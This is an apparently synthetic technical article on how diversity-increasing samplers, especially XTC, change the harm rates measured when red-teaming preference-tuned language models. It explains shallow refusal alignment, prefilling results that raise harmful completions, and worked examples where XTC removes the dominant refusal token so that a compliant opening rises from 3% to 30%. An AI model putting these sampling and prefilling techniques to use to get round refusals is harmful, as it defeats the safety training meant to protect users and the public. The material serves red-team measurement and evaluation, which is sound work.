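# How Diversity-Increasing Decoding Changes the Harm Rates Measured in Preference-Tuned Language Models

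## From token probabilities to a safety score

Red-teaming a language model means sending it requests it should decline and counting how often it complies. Testers usually report the result as one percentage, the harm rate. That percentage depends on both the model and the sampler, the separate rule that turns the model's probabilities into words. Two people who test the same model on the same requests can therefore get different harm rates if they use different samplers.

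Text appears one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For every token *i* in its vocabulary the model computes a number called a logit, *z_i*, from the prompt and whatever text has already appeared. The softmax function converts the logits into the next-token distribution:

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. The sampler picks one token, the model computes new logits with that token appended, and this repeats until the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each of those probabilities depends on the tokens before it, so an early choice affects the probabilities of all later tokens.

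Suppose a model has just received a harmful request and is about to write its first token. For simplicity, assume only six tokens are possible. The logits below are invented so that their exponentials are 70, 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three columns show truncation samplers at *T* = 1.

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
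| I | 4.25 | 70% | 94.0% | 42.9% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| Sorry | 2.71 | 15% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 16.1% | 15.5% | 16.1% |
| As | 2.08 | 8% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 8.6% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Sure | 1.39 | 4% | 0.3% | 10.3% | 0 | 4.1% | 0 |
| Here | 0.69 | 2% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 0.00 | 1% | 0.02% | 5.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusals often open with "I", "Sorry" or "As", while "Sure" and "Here" usually lead into an answer. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports the probabilities of Vicuna-7B's opening tokens under an attack that appends an optimised string to the request. "Sure" dominated, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the less probable candidates.

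Greedy decoding always picks "I". Temperature changes the relative probabilities of tokens but not their order. "I" is 17.5 times as likely as "Sure" at *T* = 1, about 306 times as likely at *T* = 0.5, and only about 4 times as likely at *T* = 2. The combined probability of the two answering tokens rises from 6% at *T* = 1 to 17.5% at *T* = 2.

A truncation sampler keeps some tokens, gives all the others probability zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The first three tokens here add up to only 93%, so top-p also keeps the fourth, "Sure". Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × 70% = 7%, so min-p keeps "As" and removes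 "Sure".

The order in which the sampler applies temperature and truncation can also change which tokens survive. If it applies *T* = 2 before min-p, the top token's probability falls to 42.9%, the threshold falls to 4.3%, and all six tokens survive. If it applies min-p first, it removes "Sure" before the temperature can raise that token's probability. Top-k with *k* = 3 keeps the same three tokens in either order. A report that gives the settings without their order therefore doesn't fully specify the sampler. All three rules remove tokens from the unlikely end of the list, whereas XTC, a head-exclusion sampler, removes them from the likely end.

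### What preference tuning does to the distribution

The example is deliberately lopsided because models trained to refuse tend to have distributions of this shape at the start of a refusal. Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further on demonstrations of the behaviour they want. In preference tuning, which comes next, people (or models used in their place) compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, which for a harmful request is often a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgements and train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model to the pairs without a separate reward model.

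This procedure turns small preferences into large ones. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal solution of the RLHF objective as

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β *r*(*x*, *y*))

where π_base is the starting model, *r* is the reward of response *y* to prompt *x*, and β grows as the penalty weakens. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start, and let one score 0.2 higher. With β = 20 the optimum makes it e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other. A slight majority among the annotators can in this way become near-certainty in the model.

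Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early, careful measurement of the narrowing in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, with a penalty that corresponds to β = 20, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs at *T* = 1. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT alone, in both word sequences and meaning. A metric that counts contradictions between outputs showed no meaningful difference. Initial experiments on instruction-following models also showed none, though the researchers suspected that their metrics worked poorly on long outputs. The formula implies that a heavier penalty should keep the model near its broader starting point, but when they raised the penalty, diversity for a given post fell further.

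More recent work finds that part of the loss occurs before preference tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each training stage on 15 tasks, again with 16 outputs per prompt. The estimated number of effectively distinct outputs fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. In the line of models that reason at length before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity and DPO another 4%. In the line that answers directly, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. Variety of wording held steady or rose, so the finished models mostly reworded the same content. None of the 15 tasks measured refusals, so these figures may not apply to them.

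Stock wording does turn up in particular places, such as characters' names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias recurred often. Without any countermeasure, two characters picked at random from one model's output had on average a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name. Citing earlier work, the researchers name annotators' preference for familiar text as one cause. Refusals are similar, since one polite formula will do for almost any request.

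For sampling, the most useful measurement is at the level of single tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the exponential of the average entropy per token. They call this the branching factor and interpret it as the effective number of plausible next tokens. In the six-token example, it is about 2.7 at *T* = 1 and 4.7 at *T* = 2. Overall, tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models, and in some cases the figure at the start of a response dropped from 12 to 1.2.

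Yang and colleagues argue, roughly, that the sampler hardly matters for a tuned model. On science and mathematics questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost 3% of its accuracy when they moved from *T* = 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 to unrestricted sampling at *T* = 1, while the base model lost 19%. But the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 20%, so the claim doesn't hold for every tuned model. Accuracy can also hide changes that matter for safety, because one bad response in fifty barely moves a benchmark average but may be the entire finding of a safety test.

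### Why the first few tokens carry so much of the refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful instructions to two tuned models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". Refusals start so predictably that in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) can usually tell whether a model is refusing after a few greedily decoded tokens.

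These openings strongly influence whether the rest of the response is a refusal. When Qi and colleagues forced the untuned Llama-2-7B base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harm rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had any safety training, but both had learned from their training text how a sentence that starts with an apology tends to continue. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by raising the probability of a few opening words.

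To see whether it does so in practice, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same 330 instructions and fed them, token by token, to each tuned model and its base model. At every position they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions, which is zero when the distributions match and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so the tuned models differed from their base models mainly at the start of a response. When they started the response with more tokens from a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

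They attribute this to the training data. Human demonstrators do not naturally write responses that start to comply and then refuse. RLHF rewards the model only for text it generates itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful beginnings from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also argues that learning concentrates on the tokens that start a refusal. The rest of the refusal follows from its opening, so later tokens contribute little to the gradient, the signal by which training changes a model.

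Later tests have mostly found the same pattern under ordinary training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) uses a different measure of divergence between tuned and base models and also finds that it declines along the response. It reports that the tokens on which the base model's preferences persist are mostly punctuation and formatting, so the gap between the two models at a given position is only a rough guide to safety there. *A2D* (2025) repeats the test on diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in any order, and finds that the divergence also declines over the decoding steps.

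The pattern depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a staged curriculum suppress the tokens of unsafe responses. Across three models, the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under the curriculum. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to harmful prompts. There is also evidence that models with shallow refusals can still recognize harmful text deep into a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into a response and reads the model's internal states there. The states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the response had gone.

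Qi and colleagues' claim seems right for the standard safety training methods of its time. If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, the sampler's first few draws largely determine whether the model refuses, and a single draw of "Sure" puts the model in a context that safety training barely affected. A model whose safety training extends to later tokens may still refuse after that draw. Testers need to measure this to know which kind of model they have.

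### The parts of a red-team measurement

A basic measurement needs a set of test prompts, a sampler to generate responses, and a judge to label them. Write *D* for the prompts, *S* for the sampler and *J* for the judge. The harm rate is then an average over the prompts:

*H* = (1/|*D*|) Σ_{x in D} Pr[ *J* labels *y* harmful ], with *y* a response to *x* under *S*

Testers estimate the probability inside the sum from however many responses they generate. Different ways of counting several responses to one prompt give different harm rates, such as the one-shot and at-least-one rates. The name for the result also varies between papers. Qi and colleagues call it a harmfulness rate without an attack and an attack success rate under attack.

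Their own set-up is simple. It uses 330 instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, covering 11 kinds of harmful use. GPT-4 judges the outputs, and the score is the share of test cases with a harmful output. Howard and colleagues use a more elaborate set-up with 2,650 prompts, of which 1,300 call for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer, so they can also detect when a model refuses too much. They sample at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with ten random seeds at each (a seed fixes the random draws so that a run can be repeated), and label each response by majority vote among three judge models. They stop responses at 128 tokens to keep the cost down, so anything harmful that would have appeared later in a response is not counted.

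Greedy decoding gives only one response per prompt, so the probability inside the sum is either 0 or 1. The six-token example would count as a refusal if the text after "I" went on to decline, and the 6% probability on "Sure" and "Here" would not affect the score. A model sampling at *T* = 1 would produce one of those openings about six times in every hundred requests, though whether the response was harmful would depend on the later tokens.

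Results from Howard and colleagues suggest how much a greedy test can miss at a high temperature. They sampled ten responses at *T* = 2.0 to each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. Across seven models, an average of 91.9% of these responses were still coherent refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten was a coherent response that did not refuse. These are not harm rates, because some of the prompts were harmless and a response can fail to refuse without being harmful. A greedy test checks only one response per prompt, while users receive samples from many possible responses, so the remaining question is how much harm there is in the responses that the test doesn't check.

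## Choosing a sampler that excludes the most likely tokens

A sampler can reach responses that a greedy test misses by removing the tokens that greedy decoding would pick. In *XTC*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) describe such a sampler, which they designed to make fiction less formulaic. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from creative writing.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, writing as p-e-w, had proposed XTC two years earlier in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)* (p-e-w, 2024), as an addition to text-generation-webui, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Weidmann pointed out that temperature and truncation both keep the most likely token ranked first. If the most likely continuation is a cliché, raising the temperature makes it less frequent but also makes nonsensical tokens more frequent. XTC removes the most likely token when another token is also plausible.

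### How XTC changes a distribution

XTC has two settings, a probability threshold τ and an intervention probability ρ. At each position it collects the eligible tokens, meaning all those with a probability of at least τ:

*E* = { *v* : *p*(*v*) ≥ τ }

If *E* contains fewer than two tokens, XTC leaves the distribution unchanged. If it contains two or more, XTC intervenes with probability ρ and otherwise does nothing. When it intervenes, it keeps the least likely token in *E* and removes the others, which form the set *R*. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

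*q*(*v*) = 0 for *v* in *R*

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / (1 − Σ_{r in R} *p*(*r*)) for every other token

Tokens below the threshold stay available, but the eligible token that XTC keeps is now the most likely one.

In p-e-w's example, a story has reached the words "shivers down her", and the next token is "spine" with a probability of 79% or "back" with a probability of 12%. The other three tokens below are invented to complete the distribution, and τ is 0.1.

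| Token | T = 1 | XTC when it intervenes | XTC on average, ρ = 0.5 | T = 2 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spine | 79% | 0 | 39.5% | 50.8% | 86.8% |
| back | 12% | 57.1% | 34.6% | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| arms | 4% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0 |
| neck | 3% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 0 |
| legs | 2% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 8.1% | 0 |

Only "spine" and "back" reach 10%. XTC removes "spine" and divides the other tokens' probabilities by 0.21, so "back" remains three times as likely as "arms". Weidmann and colleagues prove that XTC always preserves the odds among surviving tokens, and that *q* is the closest distribution to *p*, measured by KL divergence, that gives the removed tokens zero probability. Both results are correct, but they hold for any sampler that deletes tokens and renormalises, including top-k, so they are no reason to prefer XTC.

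A more useful quantity is the average probability that XTC removes at a position. To calculate it, subtract the probability of the least likely eligible token from the total for all eligible tokens, then multiply by ρ. Here it is 0.5 × 0.79, or 39.5%. Weidmann and colleagues suggest logging it because it distinguishes positions where XTC swaps two nearly equal options from those where it discards most of the distribution, as in this example. Removing the top token also makes the unlikely ones much more probable. The combined probability of "arms", "neck" and "legs" rises from 9% to 43%. This is one reason to run a truncation sampler first, as p-e-w recommends.

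The threshold also determines when XTC can't act. Two tokens can't both exceed 50%, so a τ above 0.5 switches XTC off. With τ at 0.1, XTC can't act when the top token is above 90%, because no other token can reach 10%. Below that level, XTC can remove a token even when its probability is high. A commenter on the original proposal gave the example of one token at 85% and another at 11%, and noted that the first might be the answer to a sum. If XTC intervenes, it removes the 85% token, and the other rises to 73% after renormalization.

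p-e-w replied to a similar objection that a token with a 10% chance is viable almost by definition, and that if choosing it derails the model, ordinary sampling can derail the model too. This is true, but the frequencies are very different. Ordinary sampling picks the second token 11% of the time, while XTC with ρ = 0.5 picks it 42% of the time. Over a few hundred tokens, a mistake that was occasional becomes routine.

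Some commenters wanted a threshold relative to the top token's probability, as in min-p. For "back" to be eligible alongside "spine", that threshold could be at most about 15% of the top probability. p-e-w applies the same rule to "Behind the door there was a", where the top four tokens have probabilities of 12%, 11%, 10% and 9%. The threshold would then be 1.8%, and the sampler would remove every token above it except the least likely of them, leaving mostly very unlikely tokens. An absolute threshold avoids this, but the same τ can behave differently across models. When a user complained that XTC had made a large Mistral model "much dumber", p-e-w suggested that the probabilities of Mistral's top tokens are closer together, so more of them reach 0.1 and XTC removes more sensible choices.

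### Protected tokens

Early users found that XTC sometimes produced very long responses or dense blocks of text without line breaks. The likely reason is that a newline or end-of-response marker is often the top choice at the end of a paragraph, and XTC removes the top choice if another token also passes its probability threshold. p-e-w opposed exempting these tokens, arguing that every sampler affects length, and reported no such problem in several thousand messages from models of up to 35 billion parameters. The complaints mostly concerned models of 70 billion or more. Another participant replied that XTC is much more likely to remove newlines and end markers because it cuts the likeliest tokens, while other samplers cut only unlikely ones. The program's maintainer kept an exemption for both tokens.

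The version of XTC in Weidmann and colleagues can optionally protect tokens from removal. If the set to be removed contains a protected token, XTC leaves the whole distribution unchanged at that position. However, XTC can still make a protected token more likely. When the end marker is the least likely eligible token, XTC keeps it and makes it the most likely token, so the response may stop early. This matters in a red-team test because the response may end before its harmful part.

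XTC implementations differ in their settings as well as their protected tokens. llm-samplers' *Source code for llm_samplers.xtc* documents an XTC sampler that takes a number of top tokens, an exclusion threshold and a minimum probability, but no intervention probability. A test report that gives only "XTC" and two numbers could therefore describe more than one sampler.

### How it differs from temperature and truncation

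In the "shivers" example, *T* = 2 lowers "spine" to 50.8%, but it remains the most likely token. Temperature and XTC differ more at positions where the model is nearly certain, such as one where a token with 95% probability is perhaps a closing bracket and another with 5% is a mistake. XTC with τ = 0.1 does nothing there because it acts only where at least two tokens reach the threshold. Temperature rescales the probabilities at every position, so *T* = 2 raises the mistake to almost 19%.

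XTC may still intervene at a large share of positions on open-ended prompts. Weidmann and colleagues describe it as "sparse in time", but in their diagnostics it was active at about 40% of 64 generated positions, with about 1.5 eligible tokens per position.

If top-k or top-p keeps a token, it also keeps every more likely token, which follows from the formal definitions in *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026). XTC, by contrast, can remove the most likely token and keep the second most likely. Min-p has the opposite effect to XTC in the "shivers" example, where it removes the three unlikely tokens and raises the probability of "spine" to 86.8%.

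Users often combine these samplers, and the order matters more with XTC than with truncation alone. If min-p at 0.1 runs first, it keeps only "spine" and "back". XTC then removes "spine", which leaves "back" with a probability of 100%. If XTC runs first, "back" becomes the top token at 57.1%, the min-p threshold falls to 5.7%, and min-p keeps all four remaining tokens. If *T* = 2 is applied before XTC, "arms" rises to 11.4% and passes XTC's threshold, so XTC removes both "spine" and "back".

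The case where only "back" survives illustrates an objection that a commenter raised on the first day of the discussion. Suppose four candidates remain after truncation and all reach τ. A high temperature would make them about equally likely, so repeated attempts would yield all four. XTC would return the least likely one every time it intervened. p-e-w answered that flattening the distribution discards the model's information about which tokens fit better, while XTC keeps the relative probabilities of the surviving tokens. But when only one token survives, there are no relative probabilities to keep. With ρ at 1, XTC can make a single position more predictable than it was under ordinary sampling, while a lower ρ lets the other candidates back in some of the time. The lost variety matters for red-teaming because testers often sample many responses to one prompt and want them to differ.

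### Which of the likely tokens to remove

A sampler can exclude the most likely tokens in several ways. Weidmann and colleagues compared four rules on Gemma 3 27B with ρ = 1 and τ = 0.1: keeping the least likely eligible token (the published rule), keeping the second most likely eligible token, keeping a random eligible token, and dropping only the most likely token.

The published rule gave the highest Distinct-2, 0.494 against 0.307 for the baseline. It also lowered the repeat trigram rate, the share of three-word sequences that occur more than once in a text, from 0.446 to 0.288. Dropping only the top token gave a Distinct-2 of 0.434 and a repeat trigram rate of 0.330. The paper reports that keeping the second or a random token did worse than the published rule, but its text gives no figures for either. The published rule also did best on two other models, raising Distinct-2 from 0.610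 to 0.715 on DeepSeek R1 14B and from 0.504 to 0.576 on Gemma 3 12B.

Dropping the top token alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain in Distinct-2 and almost three-quarters of the fall in repetition, so their results don't fully support their conclusion that a sampler has to remove several dominant tokens for head exclusion to be effective. The rules also overlap more than the comparison suggests, because keeping the least likely token, keeping the second most likely, and dropping the top one differ only when three or more tokens are eligible. So most of the benefit probably comes from removing the top token, and the choice of replacement adds less. Dropping only the top token also leaves more alternatives when several tokens are eligible, which could suit a tester who samples the same prompt many times, but nobody seems to have tested it for that purpose.

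Other methods aim for variety across whole responses. Beam search builds several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall scores. Diverse beam search also divides the candidates into groups and penalises a group for resembling the others. A tester who can't see token probabilities can ask the model for variety. In verbalized sampling, the tester prompts the model for several answers and its own estimate of each one's probability. Mozo Quesada and colleagues first had each story written with placeholders for the names, then asked for five sets of character names in this way and drew one according to the stated probabilities. The two steps together cut name collisions by 89% on average. Banning common names worked less well, because the models began to overuse other names and used fewer real ones.

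XTC might cause the same displacement. In the demonstration that accompanied the proposal, p-e-w praised XTC for replacing the overused fantasy name "Eldoria" with "Eldrida". One sample can't show whether "Eldrida" would become the next cliché. If the same two tokens compete every time, a sampler that always keeps the less likely one will repeat that token instead.

### Measuring diversity

The main results for XTC use Distinct-2, the fraction of two-word sequences in a text that are different. The sentence "the rain fell and the rain fell" contains six two-word sequences, of which four are different, so its Distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Distinct-2 measures repetition within a single text, so a model that gave the same paragraph in response to every request could score close to 1 if that paragraph repeated few word pairs. Random words would also score well. Longer texts tend to score lower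 because common word pairs recur, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that common diversity measures favour short text. The baseline for Gemma 3 27B is 0.609 in the main creative test and 0.307 in the comparison of exclusion rules, so a Distinct-2 figure is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and response lengths.

Self-BLEU-4 compares different responses to the same prompt. BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share, and Self-BLEU-4 averages this over pairs of responses, so a lower value means more variety. Unlike Distinct-2, it can detect when a model repeats itself across attempts. It doesn't account for paraphrase, so ten refusals with different wordings would score as diverse.

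Embedding distance is meant to account for paraphrase. A separate model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and the measure is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors, which grows with the angle between them. Two paraphrases should have similar vectors even if they share few words. But the result depends on the embedding model, and an incoherent response can have a vector far from all the others without containing a new idea.

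The measures can disagree about the same sampler. Weidmann and colleagues report these figures for Gemma 3 27B:

| Measure | Baseline, T = 1 | T = 1.3 | XTC, medium setting | XTC, ρ = 0.75, τ = 0.05 | T = 1.3 with that XTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 (higher is more diverse) | 0.609 | 0.742 | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.841 |
| Self-BLEU-4 (lower is more diverse) | 0.273 | 0.191 | 0.225 | 0.152 | 0.113 |
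| Embedding distance (higher is more diverse) | 0.291 | 0.356 | 0.293 | 0.352 | 0.448 |

At the medium setting, XTC raised Distinct-2 by 8% but barely changed embedding distance, which suggests that it varied the wording much more than the meaning. Only the stronger setting increased embedding distance meaningfully, and a temperature of 1.3 without XTC increased it by about the same amount. Changes in meaning matter more for red-teaming, because a reworded refusal still counts as a refusal.

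### What the creative-writing tests found

The main experiment used 24 creative prompts in 12 genres, with eight responses per prompt for each sampler. On Gemma 3 27B, XTC with ρ = 1 and τ = 0.1 raised Distinct-2 from 0.609 to 0.689. The score rose on all 24 prompts, and the rate of repeated trigrams fell on 22. Top-p and typical-p, another truncation sampler, scored below the baseline on Distinct-2, as expected of rules that make the most likely tokens more probable. Across four models, Weidmann and colleagues report that XTC raised Distinct-2 by 11% to 15% and reduced repeated trigrams by 27% to 47%.

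XTC can be expected to increase variety of wording, because it keeps removing the model's most likely tokens. It is less clear that XTC does better than a higher temperature. Raising the temperature to *T* = 1.3 alone gave a Distinct-2 of 0.742, well above XTC's 0.689 on the same model from the same baseline, although Weidmann and colleagues write that XTC achieved the best score on every metric in the main comparison. XTC scored higher than *T* = 1.3 only at the more aggressive setting with τ = 0.05. The case for XTC therefore depends on whether it gains diversity with less loss of quality than a higher temperature.

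For a human test, they paired responses to 100 prompts, one sampled at *T* = 1 and one with XTC at ρ = 1 and τ = 0.1. They recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and three of them judged each pair without knowing which response was which. For creativity, the raters preferred XTC in 62.3% of comparisons and the baseline in 21.0%, and called the rest ties. For quality and fluency, XTC won or tied 84.4% of the time. The three judgements of each pair aren't independent, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the certainty of the result, but the margin on creativity is wide enough to remain significant after correcting for this. The raters didn't compare XTC with a higher temperature, so their preference might be for more varied text in general.

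Automated judges rated XTC less favorably. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o scored 24 paired samples from the same model on a five-point scale. Both found less repetition with XTC, but only GPT-4o found a clear gain in creativity. On overall quality, Claude scored XTC 0.09 points lower than the baseline and GPT-4o scored it 0.05 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Weidmann and colleagues take this as support for the view that XTC doesn't reduce quality. They also say that the judges agree in direction on every criterion, but the two overall quality scores differ in direction. The 95% interval for Claude's quality score difference runs from −0.41 to +0.23, so the test can't exclude a loss of about 0.4 points.

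The results for the smaller Gemma 3 12B are more concerning. Claude's ratings showed no gain in creativity from XTC and a drop in fluency of 0.21 points, with an interval that just reaches zero. When XTC was combined with *T* = 1.3, fluency fell by 0.67 points. The same combination had produced the highest diversity scores on the 27B model.

The best evidence that XTC costs less than temperature comes from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or word count. The score is the share of prompts for which a response meets every instruction. Weidmann and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3 70B:

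| Sampler | IFEval score | Change | Distinct-2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, T = 1 | 81.2% | – | – |
| XTC, ρ = 0.25 | 80.8% | −0.4 points | 8.0% |
| XTC, ρ = 0.50 | 79.5% | −1.7 points | 13.5% |
| T = 1.15 | 72.4% | −8.8 points | 14.0% |

For a similar gain in Distinct-2, temperature reduced accuracy about five times as much as XTC did. This is plausible because tokens that an instruction dictates often have probabilities above 90%, where temperature can still change the output but XTC can't act. But the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores and says that the per-prompt data still have to be retrieved from the machine that ran the test. With about 500 prompts, roughly the size of IFEval, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 1.7 points. The drop for XTC could therefore be noise, or the true drop could be several points. Noise is unlikely to explain the 8.8-point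 drop for temperature, but testing a single temperature on a single model isn't enough to establish the fivefold ratio.

The creativity result and the IFEval result also come from different settings. The human raters saw XTC at ρ = 1, but the IFEval tests only went up to ρ = 0.5, so nobody measured how well a model follows instructions at the setting people preferred. Other tests in the paper suggest that performance would drop sharply there. On code tasks, the pass rate fell significantly once ρ exceeded 0.15, and the threshold for extracting structured data was 0.20.

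### Checking the numbers

The paper reports that mean Distinct-2 for DeepSeek R1 14B rose from 0.615 to 0.751 and gives the gain as 13.6%, but the relative increase is 22%. The 13.6% is probably a difference in percentage points mislabeled as a percentage change, since the other three models' percentages match their means. If so, the gains across the four models range from 11% to 22% and average 15.4%, rather than the stated 13.3%.

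Correcting the error makes XTC look stronger, but it weakens the claim that the gain increases steadily with model size. In order of size, the corrected gains are 11.4%, 22.1%, 13.1% and 15.1%. Even at its uncorrected 13.6%, the 14-billion-parameter model gained more than the 27-billion one. The graph that shows the trend leaves DeepSeek out. The gains also come from different XTC settings, because the paper reports the strongest condition for each model. DeepSeek and Gemma 3 12B were tested on only ten prompts.

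The paper also has smaller discrepancies. It gives Distinct-2 as both 0.689 and 0.673 for the same model, XTC setting and prompt set. Its text reports that XTC at ρ = 0.75 beats *T* = 1.3 on five of ten metrics, but the numbers beside it show XTC ahead on nine. All this suggests that the paper needs another round of checking before anyone relies on its exact percentages, but not that the basic effect is false.

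All the models were quantised, meaning their weights had been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Rounding changes the logits slightly, so a token near the threshold can gain or lose eligibility. Weidmann and colleagues found no qualitative difference between a four-bit and a six-bit version of Gemma 3 27B, but they didn't test a model at full precision. Weidmann, the paper's first author, invented the sampler. No independent group appears to have published a test of XTC, so the evidence for its advantage over temperature comes from this one team.

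### A warning from the min-p dispute

The history of min-p is a reason to wait for outside tests of XTC. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025) introduced min-p and claimed that it produced better and more varied text than established samplers, especially at high temperatures. Allen Roush and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both that paper and the XTC paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, selected the min-p paper for an oral presentation. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) then re-examined the paper's evidence and concluded that it didn't support the claim.

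Schaeffer and colleagues first re-examined the human ratings from the original min-p study. The study had collected scores for three samplers but left out those for plain temperature sampling, about a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 comparisons of min-p with the other two samplers, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them before correction for multiple tests and in one afterwards. The original analysis had pooled all conditions into a single test, including one in which top-p ran at *p* = 0.1, a setting so restrictive that it lowered top-p's average. The min-p team later added the missing scores and ran a second human study, which applied temperature before truncation instead of after it. According to the critics, min-p led in that study only under conditions where every sampler scored poorly.

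A sampler tested at many settings has more chances to score high than one run at a single default. In the min-p paper's automated-judge tests, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues controlled for tuning in their own experiment. They ran four samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with nine model sizes in both base and tuned versions, using 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation sampler. Then they drew equal numbers of settings for every sampler and compared the best scores. In a blog post, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. After the min-p team objected to the prompt format, min-p did better for two models in a second run.

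The sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that one sampler's apparent advantage over another can disappear once each gets the same amount of tuning. It doesn't prove that min-p is useless. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where overall performance is worse. They also say that their conclusions rest on the original evidence and on data from the original code, and that new evidence could change them. The sweep measured correct answers to mathematics problems, so it is weak evidence about variety in fiction.

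The evidence for XTC has a similar weakness. Weidmann and colleagues tested XTC at 16 combinations of ρ and τ and reported the strongest condition for each model. They calibrated the competing samplers on separate prompts but reported most of them at one setting each in the comparisons. On Gemma 3 27B, Distinct-2 was 0.598 with min-p at 0.1 and 0.673 with XTC. A looser min-p setting might have narrowed the gap. A fair test would give every sampler the same number of settings and compare them at equal diversity, as the IFEval test was meant to do with a single temperature.

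For a red team, the paper's most important gap is that neither its 60 experiments nor its appendices test harmful prompts. Weidmann and colleagues warn that XTC could make spam, deception and disinformation more varied, and they call for "evaluation on harmful-use prompts in addition to benign ones". They also list safety-critical instruction following among the tasks that XTC can harm, because the most likely token may be the one the task needs. Whether XTC can disrupt a refusal in this way depends on which other tokens are eligible when the refusal begins.

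## Working out which refusals a sampler can change

There appears to be no published test of XTC on harmful requests, but its definition is exact, so anyone who can read a model's probabilities at the start of a refusal can calculate how XTC would change them. The results below come from applying the definition in Weidmann and colleagues to illustrative probabilities, not from an experiment. "I" and "Sorry" stand for openings that usually lead to a refusal, and "Sure" for one that usually leads to an answer. XTC intervenes whenever it can (ρ = 1) unless a lower ρ is given.

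### One dominant refusal opening

Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 90%.

| Opening | T = 1 | XTC, τ = 0.1 | XTC, τ = 0.05 | Min-p 0.05, then XTC, τ = 0.05 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 64.7% |
| Sorry | 6% | 6% | 60% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Sure | 3% | 3% | 30% | 0 | 11.8% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 10% | 0 | 6.8% |

At τ = 0.1, only "I" reaches the threshold, so XTC does nothing. At τ = 0.05, "Sorry" reaches it too, so XTC removes "I" and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.10. This raises "Sure" from 3% to 30%, even though "Sure" is below the threshold.

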